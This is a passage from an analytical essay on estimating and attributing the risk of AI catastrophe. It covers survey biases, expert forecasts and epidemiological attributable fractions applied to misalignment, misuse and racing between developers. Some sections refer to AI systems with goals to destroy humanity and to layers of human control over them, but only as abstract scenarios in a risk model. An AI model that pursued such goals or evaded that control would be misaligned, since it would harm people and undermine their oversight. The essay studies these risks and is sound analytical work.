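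If the survey splits misuse into two categories, each equal share falls to 25%, but misuse gets two of them. Its combined figure rises from 31% to 36%. Both sets of answers add up to 100%, so checking the sum would not reveal the bias. This pull toward equal shares could explain the nearly equal medians for the named scenarios in the 2021 survey, but they could also reflect a real belief that the scenarios were about equally likely.

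### The AI Impacts surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on surveys of AI researchers that AI Impacts, a research organisation, ran in 2022 and 2023. One question was about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another was about the probability that human inability to control advanced AI systems would cause such an outcome. The second event is a narrower case of the first, so it cannot be more probable, but in 2022 the median answer was 5% to the first question and 10% to the second.

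Different people answered the two questions, so this doesn't show that anyone contradicted themselves. Only 149 people answered the broad question and 162 answered the control question. Many people answer in round numbers, so a few different answers can move the median from 5% to 10%. The difference was in the same direction but small in the much larger 2023 survey, where 47% of the 1,321 people who answered the broad question gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 51% of the 661 who answered the control question. A four-point gap between random groups of those sizes would arise by chance about one time in ten.

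The evidence that respondents gave higher answers to the narrower question, about loss of control, is therefore weak. The lack of clearly lower answers is more telling. The broad question also covers people who deliberately use AI to cause extinction, so anyone who takes misuse seriously should give a lower answer to the narrower one. Naming a mechanism may have made extinction easier to imagine, as support theory would predict. But respondents may also have thought that almost any AI catastrophe would involve a loss of control, in which case similar answers would be correct.

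Survey respondents also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The effects ranged from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of extremely bad. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome at least 10%. On the three direct questions about extinction or permanent disempowerment, one of which had a limit of 100 years, 41% to 51% gave at least 10%. Some people answered both kinds of question. The five-outcome question might be expected to produce higher estimates, since respondents were told to assume that such AI would exist. Partition dependence could explain the difference, because five categories suggest a starting point of 20% and a single yes-or-no question suggests 50%. Some respondents may also not have considered permanent disempowerment extremely bad.

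In 2023 the median answer was 5% for three of the four questions and 10% for the fourth. AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025 presents this similarity as a sign that the finding is robust. It does suggest that the numbers don't result from one strange phrase, but people who paid little attention to the differences between the questions would also give similar answers.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

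From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did little to change either group's views. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or reduce the world's population below 5,000. Unlike the AI Impacts questions, this question excluded futures in which people survive but are disempowered. A separate question defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

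Hadshar and the institute give the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100. The forecasters estimated the total separately from the parts.

| Danger by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered and natural pathogens | 1.8% | 0.012% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| **Sum of these parts** | **7.98%** | **0.47%** |
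| **Total, estimated separately** | **9.05%** | **1%** |

Here the parts add up to less than the whole, the opposite of what support theory suggests. Overlap between the parts cannot explain the shortfall, since overlap makes the sum too large. There was probably some overlap, because teams discussing AI catastrophes mentioned nuclear wars that AI had provoked and pathogens that AI had released.

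Dangers missing from the list could account for the gap, but this seems unlikely for extinction because they would need a probability of at least 0.53%. That is more than the forecasters gave to AI, which they ranked far above every other named danger. Medians need not add up even when every individual's forecasts do, and the pathogen figures come from a later survey that some participants did not answer. We therefore cannot tell from the medians alone whether individual forecasters were inconsistent.

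The experts' figures are even harder to check, because the parts and the totals come from different groups of people. AI experts gave medians of 12% for an AI catastrophe and 3% for extinction caused by AI. The totals in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction, come from experts in several fields.

A newer panel allows a better comparison. In the 2026 wave described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for the probability of a catastrophe from any source that kills more than 10% of humanity, and of one on that scale directly caused by AI. The first category includes the second, so anyone who gives the second a higher probability has made an error. It is somewhat unclear whether "directly caused" covers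 cases such as a nuclear war that AI merely makes more likely, and the two questions do not separate misuse from misalignment.

Comparisons between individuals' published estimates are even less reliable. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that "p(doom)", a popular term for an estimate of the probability of an AI disaster, means literal extinction to some people and something broader to others. Grace and colleagues cite a survey of college graduates by the tournament's organisers in which two ways of asking about existential risk from AI gave answers that differed by a factor of nearly a million, with much lower estimates when the question included examples of low-probability events. Estimates of two parts could therefore differ only because the questions used different formats.

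### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to ask experts first for the total probability of a catastrophe and then, supposing one has happened, for the share that belongs to each category. The categories should be misalignment without misuse, misuse without misalignment, both, and neither, so that the overlap stays visible and the parts add up to the total. If the total is 10% and misalignment without misuse gets 45%, its part is 4.5 percentage points.

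But the total may be the less accurate number. A forecaster who gives 10% for AI catastrophe and then 14% after going through the possible causes may have overestimated the causes, or may have overlooked some of them the first time. Asking for the total first fixes it when the forecaster has thought least about the details. The shares are also still subject to partition dependence. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, add that earlier answers can anchor later ones.

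Conditional and unconditional questions also have to be about the same event. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence had arrived by 2070 and then give the probability of human extinction. This question did not require AI to cause the extinction, although the tournament's question did. One therefore cannot recover the tournament's estimate simply by multiplying the conditional answer by the probability that such AI arrives.

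Asking about frequencies may help a little. Tversky and Koehler found a smaller excess when people judged frequencies instead of probabilities, which is a reason to ask experts how many of 100 catastrophic futures involved misalignment. This would not eliminate the problem, because the people in the car experiment were already thinking about 100 cases.

A simpler method is rescaling, in which the forecaster divides each part by the sum of the parts and multiplies by the total. The estimates of 6.5%, 5% and 0.5% from the hundred-futures example become about 5.4%, 4.2% and 0.4%, which add up to 10%. But the original estimates were all correct, so rescaling makes all of them wrong, including the figure for catastrophes that involve neither misalignment nor misuse, which didn't overlap with the others. The rescaled figures no longer show that the causes overlap, and they are the same whether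 the excess came from overlap or from exaggeration. Rescaling also doesn't correct partition dependence, since answers such as 52%, 31% and 17% already add up to 100% and would not change.

A survey can measure partition dependence by giving different lists to randomly chosen groups. In the example above, splitting misuse in two raised its combined figure from 31% to 36% and its equal share from 33⅓% to 50%. Dividing the 5-point rise by the 16⅔-point rise gives a weight of 0.3 for equal shares, so they contributed 0.3 × 33⅓% = 10% to the first answer. Removing that contribution gives (31% − 10%) / 0.7 = 30%, which is what the forecaster believed.

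Clemen and Ulu's *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (2008) bases a correction on a similar weighted model, and Prava and colleagues extend the approach to surveys in which earlier answers influence later ones. Both papers deal with continuous quantities, not lists of causes. Applying the method to AI risk would require many respondents and the assumption that the pull is about equally strong for every category. The method would also treat the whole change between lists as bias, although a longer list may have reminded some respondents of a danger they had overlooked.

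## Measuring a cause by the risk its removal would prevent

A forecaster can avoid sorting catastrophes altogether by asking how much of the risk would disappear without a given factor. Epidemiologists call the answer the attributable fraction:

attributable fraction = (current risk − risk without the factor) / current risk

A factor gets credit for every catastrophe that its removal would prevent, even if another factor was also necessary. In the hundred-futures example, removing misalignment prevents the 10 catastrophes that needed only misalignment, the 35 that also needed racing and the 10 that also needed misuse. It doesn't prevent the 10 for which misuse alone would have been enough. If the total risk is 10%, the risk without misalignment is 4.5%, so the attributable fraction is (10% − 4.5%) / 10% = 55%. Racing also has an attributable fraction of 55%, since it was necessary in 55 of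 the futures.

The attributable fraction is a net figure. If ending the race caused catastrophes in 5 futures that would otherwise have been safe, the number of catastrophes would fall by 50 instead of 55, and racing's attributable fraction would be 50%. A factor that prevents more catastrophes than it causes has a negative attributable fraction.

Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, found that the term was used for at least three different quantities. The one defined here is their "excess fraction", which excludes cases that the factor contributed to but that would have happened anyway.

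The amount of risk prevented also depends on the period measured. Erren and Morfeld point out in *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* (2011) that everyone dies once, so removing a cause of death can only postpone deaths. Ending an AI race might similarly delay a catastrophe from 2038 to 2045. That catastrophe would count as prevented if the risk were measured up to 2040, but not if it were measured up to 2050.

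Calculating an attributable fraction also means assuming that the factor is a cause. Erren and Morfeld criticise researchers who estimated how many British breast cancers were attributable to shift work, which an international panel had classed only as "probably" carcinogenic. There is less evidence for most proposed causes of an AI catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster thinks racing is equally likely to have an attributable fraction of 40% or no effect, with the same total risk either way. The average attributable fraction is 20%, but reporting both possibilities would be more informative.

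### Levin's formula

The epidemiologist Morton Levin introduced the measure in a 1953 paper on lung cancer. His formula uses only the prevalence p, which is the proportion of people exposed to the factor, and the relative risk RR, which is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people.

attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

To derive the formula, let r be the risk among unexposed people. The risk among exposed people is then RR × r, and the average risk over everyone is r × (1 + p(RR − 1)). Without the exposure, everyone's risk would be r. Subtracting r from the average and dividing the result by the average gives the formula, since r cancels out.

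For AI, p is the proportion of possible futures that contain the factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of futures have a race and that a race triples the risk from 5% to 15%. The total risk is 20% × 5% + 80% × 15% = 13%, and without a race it would be 5%. The formula gives 1.6/2.6, or about 62%, which equals (13% − 5%) / 13%.

Prevalence can matter more than the strength of the effect. A factor that multiplies the risk by 20 but occurs in 1% of futures has an attributable fraction of 16%. One that multiplies the risk by 1.5 but occurs in 80% of futures has an attributable fraction of 29%.

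A second formula, which epidemiologists credit to Olli Miettinen, starts from the cases instead of the whole population:

attributable fraction = (proportion of cases that were exposed) × (RR − 1) / RR

In the example, 12 of every 13 catastrophes occur in futures with a race. The race raised the risk in those futures from 5% to 15%, so two thirds of their catastrophes would not have happened without it. Two thirds of 12/13 is again about 62%. The two formulas agree here because the futures with and without a race are assumed to be otherwise alike.

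Both depend on how broadly one defines the factor. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* (Levine, 2007) gives the extreme example of treating being over 15 as a risk factor for breast cancer, which would produce an attributable fraction of 100% and explain nothing. Widening a definition raises the fraction whenever the newly included people have a higher risk than those still left out. A forecaster who defines racing as "two or more companies developing advanced AI" could therefore attribute nearly all of the risk to it, while one who means reckless competition between two leading companies would get a smaller figure.

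### Choosing the comparison group

With more than one factor, "unexposed" can mean having none of them or simply lacking the one in question. Erren and Morfeld give an example with two exposures that never occur together. The first has a prevalence of 20% and a relative risk of 2, and the second has a prevalence of 30% and a relative risk of 3. Both relative risks are comparisons with people who have neither exposure. Levin's formula attributes 16.7% of cases to the first and 37.5% to the second, or 54.2% in all. But removing both exposures would prevent only 44.4% of cases.

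The discrepancy comes from the comparison group, although Erren and Morfeld take it as evidence that attributable fractions don't add up even when the exposures never overlap. To see where it comes from, suppose there are 1,000 people and the risk with neither exposure is 10%.

| Exposure | People | Risk | Cases now | Cases at a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 500 | 10% | 50 | 50 |
| First | 200 | 20% | 40 | 20 |
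| Second | 300 | 30% | 90 | 30 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | | **180** | **100** |

Removing the first exposure prevents 20 of the 180 cases (11.1%), and removing the second prevents 60 (33.3%). These are the correct attributable fractions, and they add up to the 44.4% attributable to both exposures together.

The crude calculation uses the right number of prevented cases but divides it by too small a total. For the first exposure, it applies a 10% risk to all 800 people without that exposure, although 300 of them have the second exposure and a 30% risk, so it divides 20 by 120 cases instead of 180. For the second exposure, it divides 60 by 160, also instead of 180.

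Comparing people who have the first exposure with all 800 who lack it doesn't help. The average risk among those 800 is 17.5%, which gives an attributable fraction of only 2.8%. This fraction would be right if removing the first exposure led three in eight of the people who had it to take up the second.

The solution is to compare every group with the same reference group. *Estimating risk factor attributable burden* gives a version of the formula that does this for any number of groups:

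attributable fraction = (ΣPᵢRRᵢ − ΣP′ᵢRRᵢ) / ΣPᵢRRᵢ

Here Pᵢ is the proportion of people now in group i, P′ᵢ is the proportion after the change, and RRᵢ is the group's risk relative to the reference group. The current sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.8. Removing the first exposure moves 20% of people into the reference group and lowers the sum to 1.6, so the fraction is 0.2/1.8 = 11.1%. Miettinen's formula gives the same answer, because 40 of the 180 cases had the first exposure and half of those were due to it.

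A forecaster could make this mistake by treating a commercial race and a race between governments as alternatives, comparing each with a world with no race, and applying Levin's formula to each separately.

### Ord's measure of risk factors

Toby Ord applied the same idea to existential risk factors in a March 2020 interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). His main example was war between great powers. He guessed that guaranteeing no such war over the next century would remove about a tenth of the existential risk, because countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons.

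Ord put the total risk at one in six. Great-power war has an attributable fraction of 10%, so it contributes one in 60, and pressing the button would lower the total from 16.7% to 15%. That contribution of 1.7 percentage points is much larger than the risk from asteroids, which Ord put far below 1%. He thought people worried about existential risk tended to count asteroid research as part of their field but not peace work, and he wanted a measure that could compare the two.

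Ord added that the contributions of different factors "don't have to add to one". Each figure assumes that nobody has pressed any other button, and pressing one changes how much risk the next would prevent. In the hundred-futures example, the attributable fractions for misalignment and racing add up to 110%, because 35 of the futures count towards both.

He also estimated the contribution of climate change at between 0.1% and 1%. This is somewhat larger than the one-in-a-thousand chance he gave to climate change causing an existential catastrophe directly. It comes to between 0.6% and 6% of the one-in-six total.

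Ord doubted that much of this could come from climate change making natural pandemics worse. He put the existential risk from natural pandemics at about 1 in 10,000. If extreme warming has a 1 in 20 chance of happening and would multiply that risk by ten, it adds less than 0.005 percentage points. But if strained international relations raised the risk from AI by 10 percent, bringing it to Ord's estimate of 1 in 10, they would account for about 0.9 percentage points. So a factor that slightly raises a large risk can matter far more than one that greatly raises a small risk.

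Ord called the idea of risk factors "dangerous" despite having proposed it. Better education probably lowers existential risk a little, as do many other things that people already value. Ord feared that people would use this as a reason to do general good works instead of tackling neglected, specific dangers. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, suggested that people might persuade themselves that whatever they already wanted to work on was a risk factor. Even a very large risk factor can be a poor choice for one person to work on, because so many things affect it that no individual's contribution makes much difference. The 10% figure for great-power war is the effect of eliminating such war entirely, which no funder can do. The figure therefore cannot settle how to spend money, even though the book elsewhere ties spending to a risk's contribution to the total.

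These numbers date from 2020 and were rough even then. Ord wrote that his estimates for individual dangers could easily be three times too high or too low, and *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* questions whether even that range is wide enough. The figure for war is the product of two such guesses. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord gave no new numbers and said that none of those he discussed had "moved that far". He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk from nuclear weapons had risen, and the changes for pandemics and AI were mixed. For AI, he considered more intense racing between companies bad and new government interest good. The talk is almost three years old, so he made both sets of judgements before recent AI systems appeared.

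### Learning that a factor is absent and making it absent

In the same talk, Ord gave two reasons why the risk from climate change had fallen. People had acted to reduce emissions, which made the world safer. Scientists had also found that the climate was less likely to be extremely sensitive to carbon dioxide than they had feared, so the danger had been smaller all along. He called the first change causal and the second evidential.

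The same distinction applies to his estimate for war. *The Precipice* asks how much of the risk would disappear "if you knew that the great powers would not go to war" (quoted in *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*). In the interview, the question is what would happen if someone pressed a button to prevent war. Knowing there will be no war is evidence about the kind of world we live in, whereas pressing the button changes the world. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the first question is about P(catastrophe | no war) and the second about P(catastrophe | do(no war)).

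The answers differ when war and catastrophe have a common cause. Suppose, for illustration, that the great powers deeply distrust one another in half of all futures. Distrust makes war more likely. It also makes governments less willing to cooperate on AI and pandemics, which raises the risk of catastrophe even if no war breaks out.

| Kind of future | Futures | Risk | Catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
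| Distrust and war | 250 | 24% | 60 |
| Distrust without war | 250 | 16% | 40 |
| Trust without war | 500 | 4% | 20 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **12%** | **120** |

Someone who learns that there will be no war can rule out the first row. This leaves 750 futures with 60 catastrophes, so the risk falls from 12% to 8%, a reduction of a third. Pressing the button keeps all 1,000 futures but turns the 250 with distrust and war into futures with distrust and no war, where the risk is 16%. The number of catastrophes falls from 120 to 100 and the risk from 12% to 10%, a reduction of a sixth. Learning that there will be no war lowers the risk by twice as much as pressing the button because it is also evidence that the great powers trust one another.

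Researchers have used both questions to define the attributable fraction. Levine defines the risk without the factor as the risk among people who are actually unexposed. *Estimation of attributable fractions for time-to-event outcomes* instead uses the risk there would have been if no one had been exposed. The definitions agree if exposed and unexposed people are otherwise alike, but here the first gives 33.3% and the second 16.7%.

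The choice of formula also starts to matter. Futures with war have three times the risk of futures without it, and Levin's formula with a relative risk of 3 gives 33.3%. Comparing futures with the same level of distrust gives a relative risk of 24%/16% = 1.5, but putting this adjusted figure into Levin's formula gives 11.1%, which is not the answer to either question. Miettinen's formula gives the correct 16.7%, because half of the catastrophes occur in futures with war and a third of those would not have happened without it. Erren and Morfeld warn that burden-of-disease studies often combine Levin's formula with adjusted relative risks, and they cite a published example in which this mistake biased the fraction downwards by about 15%.

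A forecaster can also get the right answer by averaging the risk without war across the levels of trust, weighting each level by how common it is among all futures: 50% × 16% + 50% × 4% = 10%. This works only if the forecaster has thought of every important common cause.

A forecaster who wants to know how worried to be after a peace treaty or the collapse of an AI race can reasonably use the first question, because the event is evidence about the world. Someone deciding whether to pursue a treaty needs the second question, which is fully precise only once we specify what the button does. If the button also removed the distrust, the risk in the example would fall to 4%.

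Correlation alone doesn't show which way the influence runs. A contributor to *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, an online discussion, points out that if a catastrophe is more likely given some factor, the factor is also more likely given a catastrophe. In their example, war occurs in 25% of all futures but in 50% of those with a catastrophe, so a definition based only on conditional probabilities would make the catastrophe a risk factor for the war. A reply, drawing on Pearl, locates causation in the difference between what one manipulates and what changes as a result, and the button adds this distinction by specifying what is manipulated.

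### Reducing a factor without removing it

Few policies could eliminate racing or misuse completely. For partial reductions, epidemiologists use the potential impact fraction:

potential impact fraction = (current risk − risk at the new level of the factor) / current risk

The attributable fraction is the special case in which the new level is zero. Achievable reductions can prevent far less harm than complete removal would. Popova, Patra and Rehm (2009), in *Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost*, estimated that smoking accounted for about 1.4 million days of hospital care in Canada in 2002, or 6.6% of the total. They then modelled the effect of a 10% price rise, counselling, nicotine replacement and advice from doctors. Together, these four measures would have prevented about 33,000 days, or 2.4% of those attributable to smoking. Even this estimate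 was probably too high, because the model assumed that the measures worked instantly, whereas people who quit can still fall ill from past smoking.

If a factor is either present or absent, halving its prevalence gives half the benefit of removing it. In the earlier example of a race that triples the risk, cutting the proportion of futures with a race from 80% to 40% would lower the total risk by 31%, half the 62% reduction from eliminating the race. Most factors also vary in intensity, which requires the formula for several groups. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that racing can be absent, mild or intense.

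| Level of racing | Relative risk | Futures now | If intense races became mild | If all racing stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Mild | 2 | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Intense | 5 | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| **Average relative risk** | | **2.7** | **1.8** | **1.0** |

Stopping all racing would lower the risk by 1.7/2.7, or 63%. An agreement that turned every intense race into a mild one would lower it by 0.9/2.7, or 33%. If the agreement succeeded only half the time, it would lower the risk by 17%.

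A policy can also make a factor less harmful without making it less common. Levine notes that the attributable fraction measures the extra risk among exposed people, which a policy might remove without ending the exposure. If a law on safety testing reduced the relative risk of an intense race from 5 to 3 but left such races as common as before, the average relative risk would fall from 2.7 to 2.1 and the total risk would fall by 22%.

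A figure for racing's share of the risk therefore means little unless the forecaster states the level of racing used for comparison. The obvious baseline for smoking is not smoking, but nobody can live with a blood pressure of zero, so researchers have to choose a healthy level instead. Racing between developers is more like blood pressure, because some competition is normal in any industry. Even if two forecasters agree about every number in the table, one who compares the present with a world without competition would attribute 63% of the risk in the example to racing, while one who compares it with a world of mild competition would attribute 33%.

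## Why attributable fractions can sum past 100%

In the hundred-futures example, the attributable fractions for misalignment and racing add up to 110% without counting misuse. In 1976 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman published a model of causation that explains why such sums can exceed 100% and why they sometimes fall short of it.

### Sufficient causes and their components

Pearce and Vandenbroucke's *Educational note* recounts that earlier definitions in epidemiology described causes one at a time. In 1957, for example, Abraham Lilienfeld defined a factor as a cause of a disease if the disease becomes less common when exposure to the factor decreases. Rothman instead began with the whole mechanism. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) illustrates this with a light switch. The light needs a power supply, good wiring and a working bulb as well as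 the switch, but people tend to think of the switch as the cause because it is usually the last thing to change.

A sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that together make the outcome happen. If any one of them were missing, the rest would not be enough to produce the outcome. Each condition is called a component cause. Epidemiologists draw the set as a pie with one slice for each component, and the disease begins when the last slice is in place. In the opening story of the two companies, the slices include the race, the misaligned system and the faulty safeguards, along with many conditions too obvious to list, such as a supply of electricity.

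Most diseases have several pies, and a component can belong to one of them or to many. A component that belongs to all of them is a necessary cause, as contaminated water would be for cholera in an example from *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*. Most known causes are neither necessary nor sufficient, but removing one still prevents the cases that depended on it, even if we don't know the other components. For example, ending the race would have prevented the catastrophe in the opening story even if nobody understood how the system became misaligned.

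Components can also act many years apart. Rothman and Greenland describe someone whose old head injury has damaged their sense of balance, and who later falls on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury and the ice belong to the same pie, so they interacted in Rothman's sense.

A component does more harm when the other components it needs are common. Rothman and Greenland give the example of yellow shanks, a trait that certain strains of fowl develop if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will see the trait in only one of them and think it genetic. Another farmer, who keeps only that strain and feeds some of the birds white corn, will blame the diet, though the mechanism is the same on both farms. Similarly, racing would have a small attributable fraction if even hurried developers nearly always produced safe systems, and a large one if they often didn't.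 Greenland and Robins therefore warn against treating attributable fractions as biological constants, since each one describes a particular population under particular conditions.

### Smoking and asbestos

The smallest useful example has two causes. Pearce and Greenland (2022) give hypothetical figures for the number of people per 1,000 who develop lung cancer over ten years:

| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
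|---|---|---|
| **No smoking** | 1 | 5 |
| **Smoking** | 10 | 35 |

Suppose that neither exposure ever prevents cancer and that nobody completes two pies. We can then divide the 35 cases among people with both exposures according to what each case needed:

- neither exposure: 1
- asbestos but not smoking: 5 − 1 = 4
- smoking but not asbestos: 10 − 1 = 9
- both: 35 − 1 − 4 − 9 = 21

Removing smoking prevents 9 + 21 = 30 of the 35 cases, or 86%. Removing asbestos prevents 4 + 21 = 25, or 71%. The two fractions add up to 157%. The published article mistakenly prints 61% for asbestos and 147% for the sum, but 25/35 is 71%.

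Removing both exposures prevents 34 of the 35 cases, or 97%. The separate figures add up to 55, more than the total number of cases, because each includes the 21 cases that needed both exposures. A campaign against smoking would prevent 30 cancers and a campaign against asbestos would prevent 25, if only one of them took place.

### Removing factors from the hundred futures

The same counting works for the hundred futures. The third column below gives the number of factors whose removal alone would have prevented the catastrophe.

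| What the catastrophe needed | Futures | Factors that were each necessary | Total credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment only | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Misuse only | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Misalignment and racing | 35 | 2 | 70 |
| Misuse and racing | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Misalignment and misuse together | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Either misalignment or misuse | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| None of the three | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | | **150** |

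Of the 100 catastrophes, removing misalignment prevents 55, removing misuse prevents 40 and removing racing prevents 55, so the attributable fractions sum to 150%. If no factor ever prevents a catastrophe, this sum is the average number of listed factors that were each necessary for a catastrophe, which here is 1.5. A forecaster who reports 150% therefore implies that, on average, a catastrophe could have been stopped in more than one way.

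The sum therefore also depends on which factors are listed. Adding "faulty safeguards" as a fourth factor would raise it without changing the futures.

To find out what removing several factors would achieve, one has to count the futures again instead of adding the separate figures.

| Factors removed | Sum of the separate figures | Catastrophes prevented together |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment and racing | 110 | 75 |
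| Misuse and racing | 95 | 75 |
| Misalignment and misuse | 95 | 95 |
| All three | 150 | 95 |

For misalignment and racing, the gap of 35 is the number of futures in which catastrophe required both. Misalignment and misuse also interact, but there is no gap because two errors cancel out. Adding the separate figures counts twice the 10 futures in which catastrophe required both factors, and it misses the 10 in which either alone was enough.

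### Why the sum has no upper limit

If a catastrophe needs many things to go wrong, the sum can be far higher than 150%. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four layers of protection, any one of which would save humanity from destruction by AI:

- Scientific barriers stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make them so.
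- Extremely powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable systems that have the goal of destroying humanity.

Destruction requires every layer to fail, so its probability is the chance that the first layer fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴ = 6.25%. Cappelen and colleagues also imagine someone who gives the layers a 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% chance of holding, for a risk of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21.6%.

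In both cases, the failure of each layer has an attributable fraction of 100%, because making any one layer certain to hold would reduce the risk to zero. The four fractions sum to 400%. A fifth layer that held half the time would raise the sum to 500% but cut the risk from 6.25% to about 3.1%, so a larger sum doesn't mean a higher risk. *The causal pie model*, an article that applies Rothman's idea to biology, adds the fractions in the same way for a household light that needs five things to work and gets "500% causality".

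The 100% figure for alignment depends on how Cappelen and colleagues define that layer. In their alignment story, the systems' goals prevent them from destroying humanity at all. If alignment meant only that systems obey their operators, terrorists with obedient systems might still destroy humanity, so a catastrophe would not always require alignment to fail.

### If misalignment accounts for 80%

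Attributable fractions can sum past 100% because a catastrophe that needed two causes counts toward the fraction for each. Suppose that 80 of 100 catastrophes needed misalignment, that 60 of those 80 also needed racing, and that 10 of the other 20 needed racing. Misalignment then has an attributable fraction of 80%, and racing has one of 70%. A forecaster who assumed that everything other than misalignment accounts for at most 20% would miss that removing racing could prevent almost as many catastrophes as removing misalignment.

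The subtraction works for the categories of a partition, and for any factor that is never necessary for the same catastrophe as misalignment. But an attributable fraction of 80% means only that a fifth of the present risk would remain without misalignment. We can't infer from it how much of the other four fifths we could also prevent by removing another factor.

In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed in an unpublished paper that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Some critics added up the percentages for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes and argued that much less than 40% was left for workplace exposures. Rothman and Greenland reject this argument because a single cancer can have many component causes and is counted in the percentage for each of them. The 40% estimate could still have been too high for other reasons.

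Two factors can even have attributable fractions of 100% each. Phenylketonuria is an inherited condition that causes intellectual disability if a child's diet contains too much phenylalanine. The disability requires both the gene and the diet, so genes and environment each have an attributable fraction of 100%.

### Krieger's critique and the case for a total of 100%

Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, finds the mistake of making causes sum to 100% throughout public health research. One of the main examples is a 1981 table by Richard Doll and Richard Peto that attributed 30% of American cancer deaths to tobacco, 35% to diet and smaller percentages to other causes. The best estimates summed to 97%. Doll and Peto knew that the percentages could overlap and hoped that nobody would add them, but readers treated the table as a division of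 the whole. When Peto published a nearly identical table in 1985, he added a line giving the total as "200 or more". A note explained that the figures came to about 100 only by coincidence.

Krieger also criticises a 2015 paper by Cristian Tomasetti and Bert Vogelstein, which reported that tissues whose stem cells divide more often tend to have more cancer. The correlation was 0.81, and they interpreted its square, about 65%, as the share of the differences in cancer risk between tissues that cell division could explain. They concluded that only a third of these differences was due to environment and inheritance, and attributed most of the rest to "bad luck", meaning random mutations.

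Clarice Weinberg and Dmitri Zaykin replied with a thought experiment. Suppose a substance doubled the rate of every cancer across the whole American population. Half of all cancers would then be due to the substance, but the correlation would stay the same and cell division would still "explain" two thirds of the differences. A factor that affects everything equally explains none of the differences between cases. Likewise, if every plausible future contained an AI race, comparing those futures could not reveal that the race mattered, even if no catastrophe would happen without it.

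Krieger argues that the mistake persists because of an old habit of setting nature against nurture, and recommends estimating what specific changes would achieve without forcing the results to add up to 100%. One study that Krieger cites estimated that a $15 minimum wage in New York City would prevent between 4% and 8% of premature deaths there. But Krieger overstates the point by saying that the contributions of several causes "must exceed 100%". The contributions of two causes cannot sum past 100% if the causes never share a pie and neither prevents harm. Even causes that sometimes act together can sum to less, as misalignment and misuse do in the hundred futures, where their total is 95%.

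Chen and Lee (2018), in *Attributing diseases to multiple pathways*, take the opposite view. They write that a sum above 100% "makes no sense" and that the measure needs correcting. They favour giving each kind of pie its own weight, including a separate weight for pies that contain both exposures. For the lung cancer example, this would give:

- background causes: 1/35, or 3%
- asbestos alone: 4/35, or 11%
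- smoking alone: 9/35, or 26%
- smoking and asbestos together: 21/35, or 60%

These weights form a partition, so they sum to 100%. The method assumes that neither exposure is ever protective and that nobody completes two pies at once. To calculate the effect of an intervention, Chen and Lee add the weights of all the pathways it would block. Removing smoking blocks 26% + 60% = 86%, and removing asbestos blocks 11% + 60% = 71%. These effects sum to the same 157%, so the weights measure something different from the attributable fraction and don't correct it.

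Their objection is stronger when the thing being divided is limited, such as money. Greenland and Robins consider a person with lung cancer who is compensated by both the party responsible for the asbestos and the party responsible for the smoking. If each pays its attributable fraction of a $1 million loss, the victim in the example above gets about $1.57 million. To avoid this, a court could decide in advance what proportion of the jointly caused cases each party should pay for. Greenland and Robins call choosing that proportion a legal problem, not a scientific one, because both exposures were equally necessary in those cases. When they wrote in 1988, courts usually made the party responsible for the asbestos pay in full. Other methods, including the Shapley value, also make the total 100% by adopting a rule for cases with several causes.

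### Redundancy

A factor gets no credit for a catastrophe it caused if the catastrophe would have happened anyway. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* (Gatto and Campbell, 2010) defines redundancy as someone acquiring the components of two or more sufficient causes. Philosophers call this pre-emption if one sufficient cause is completed before the other, and overdetermination if both are completed at the same moment.

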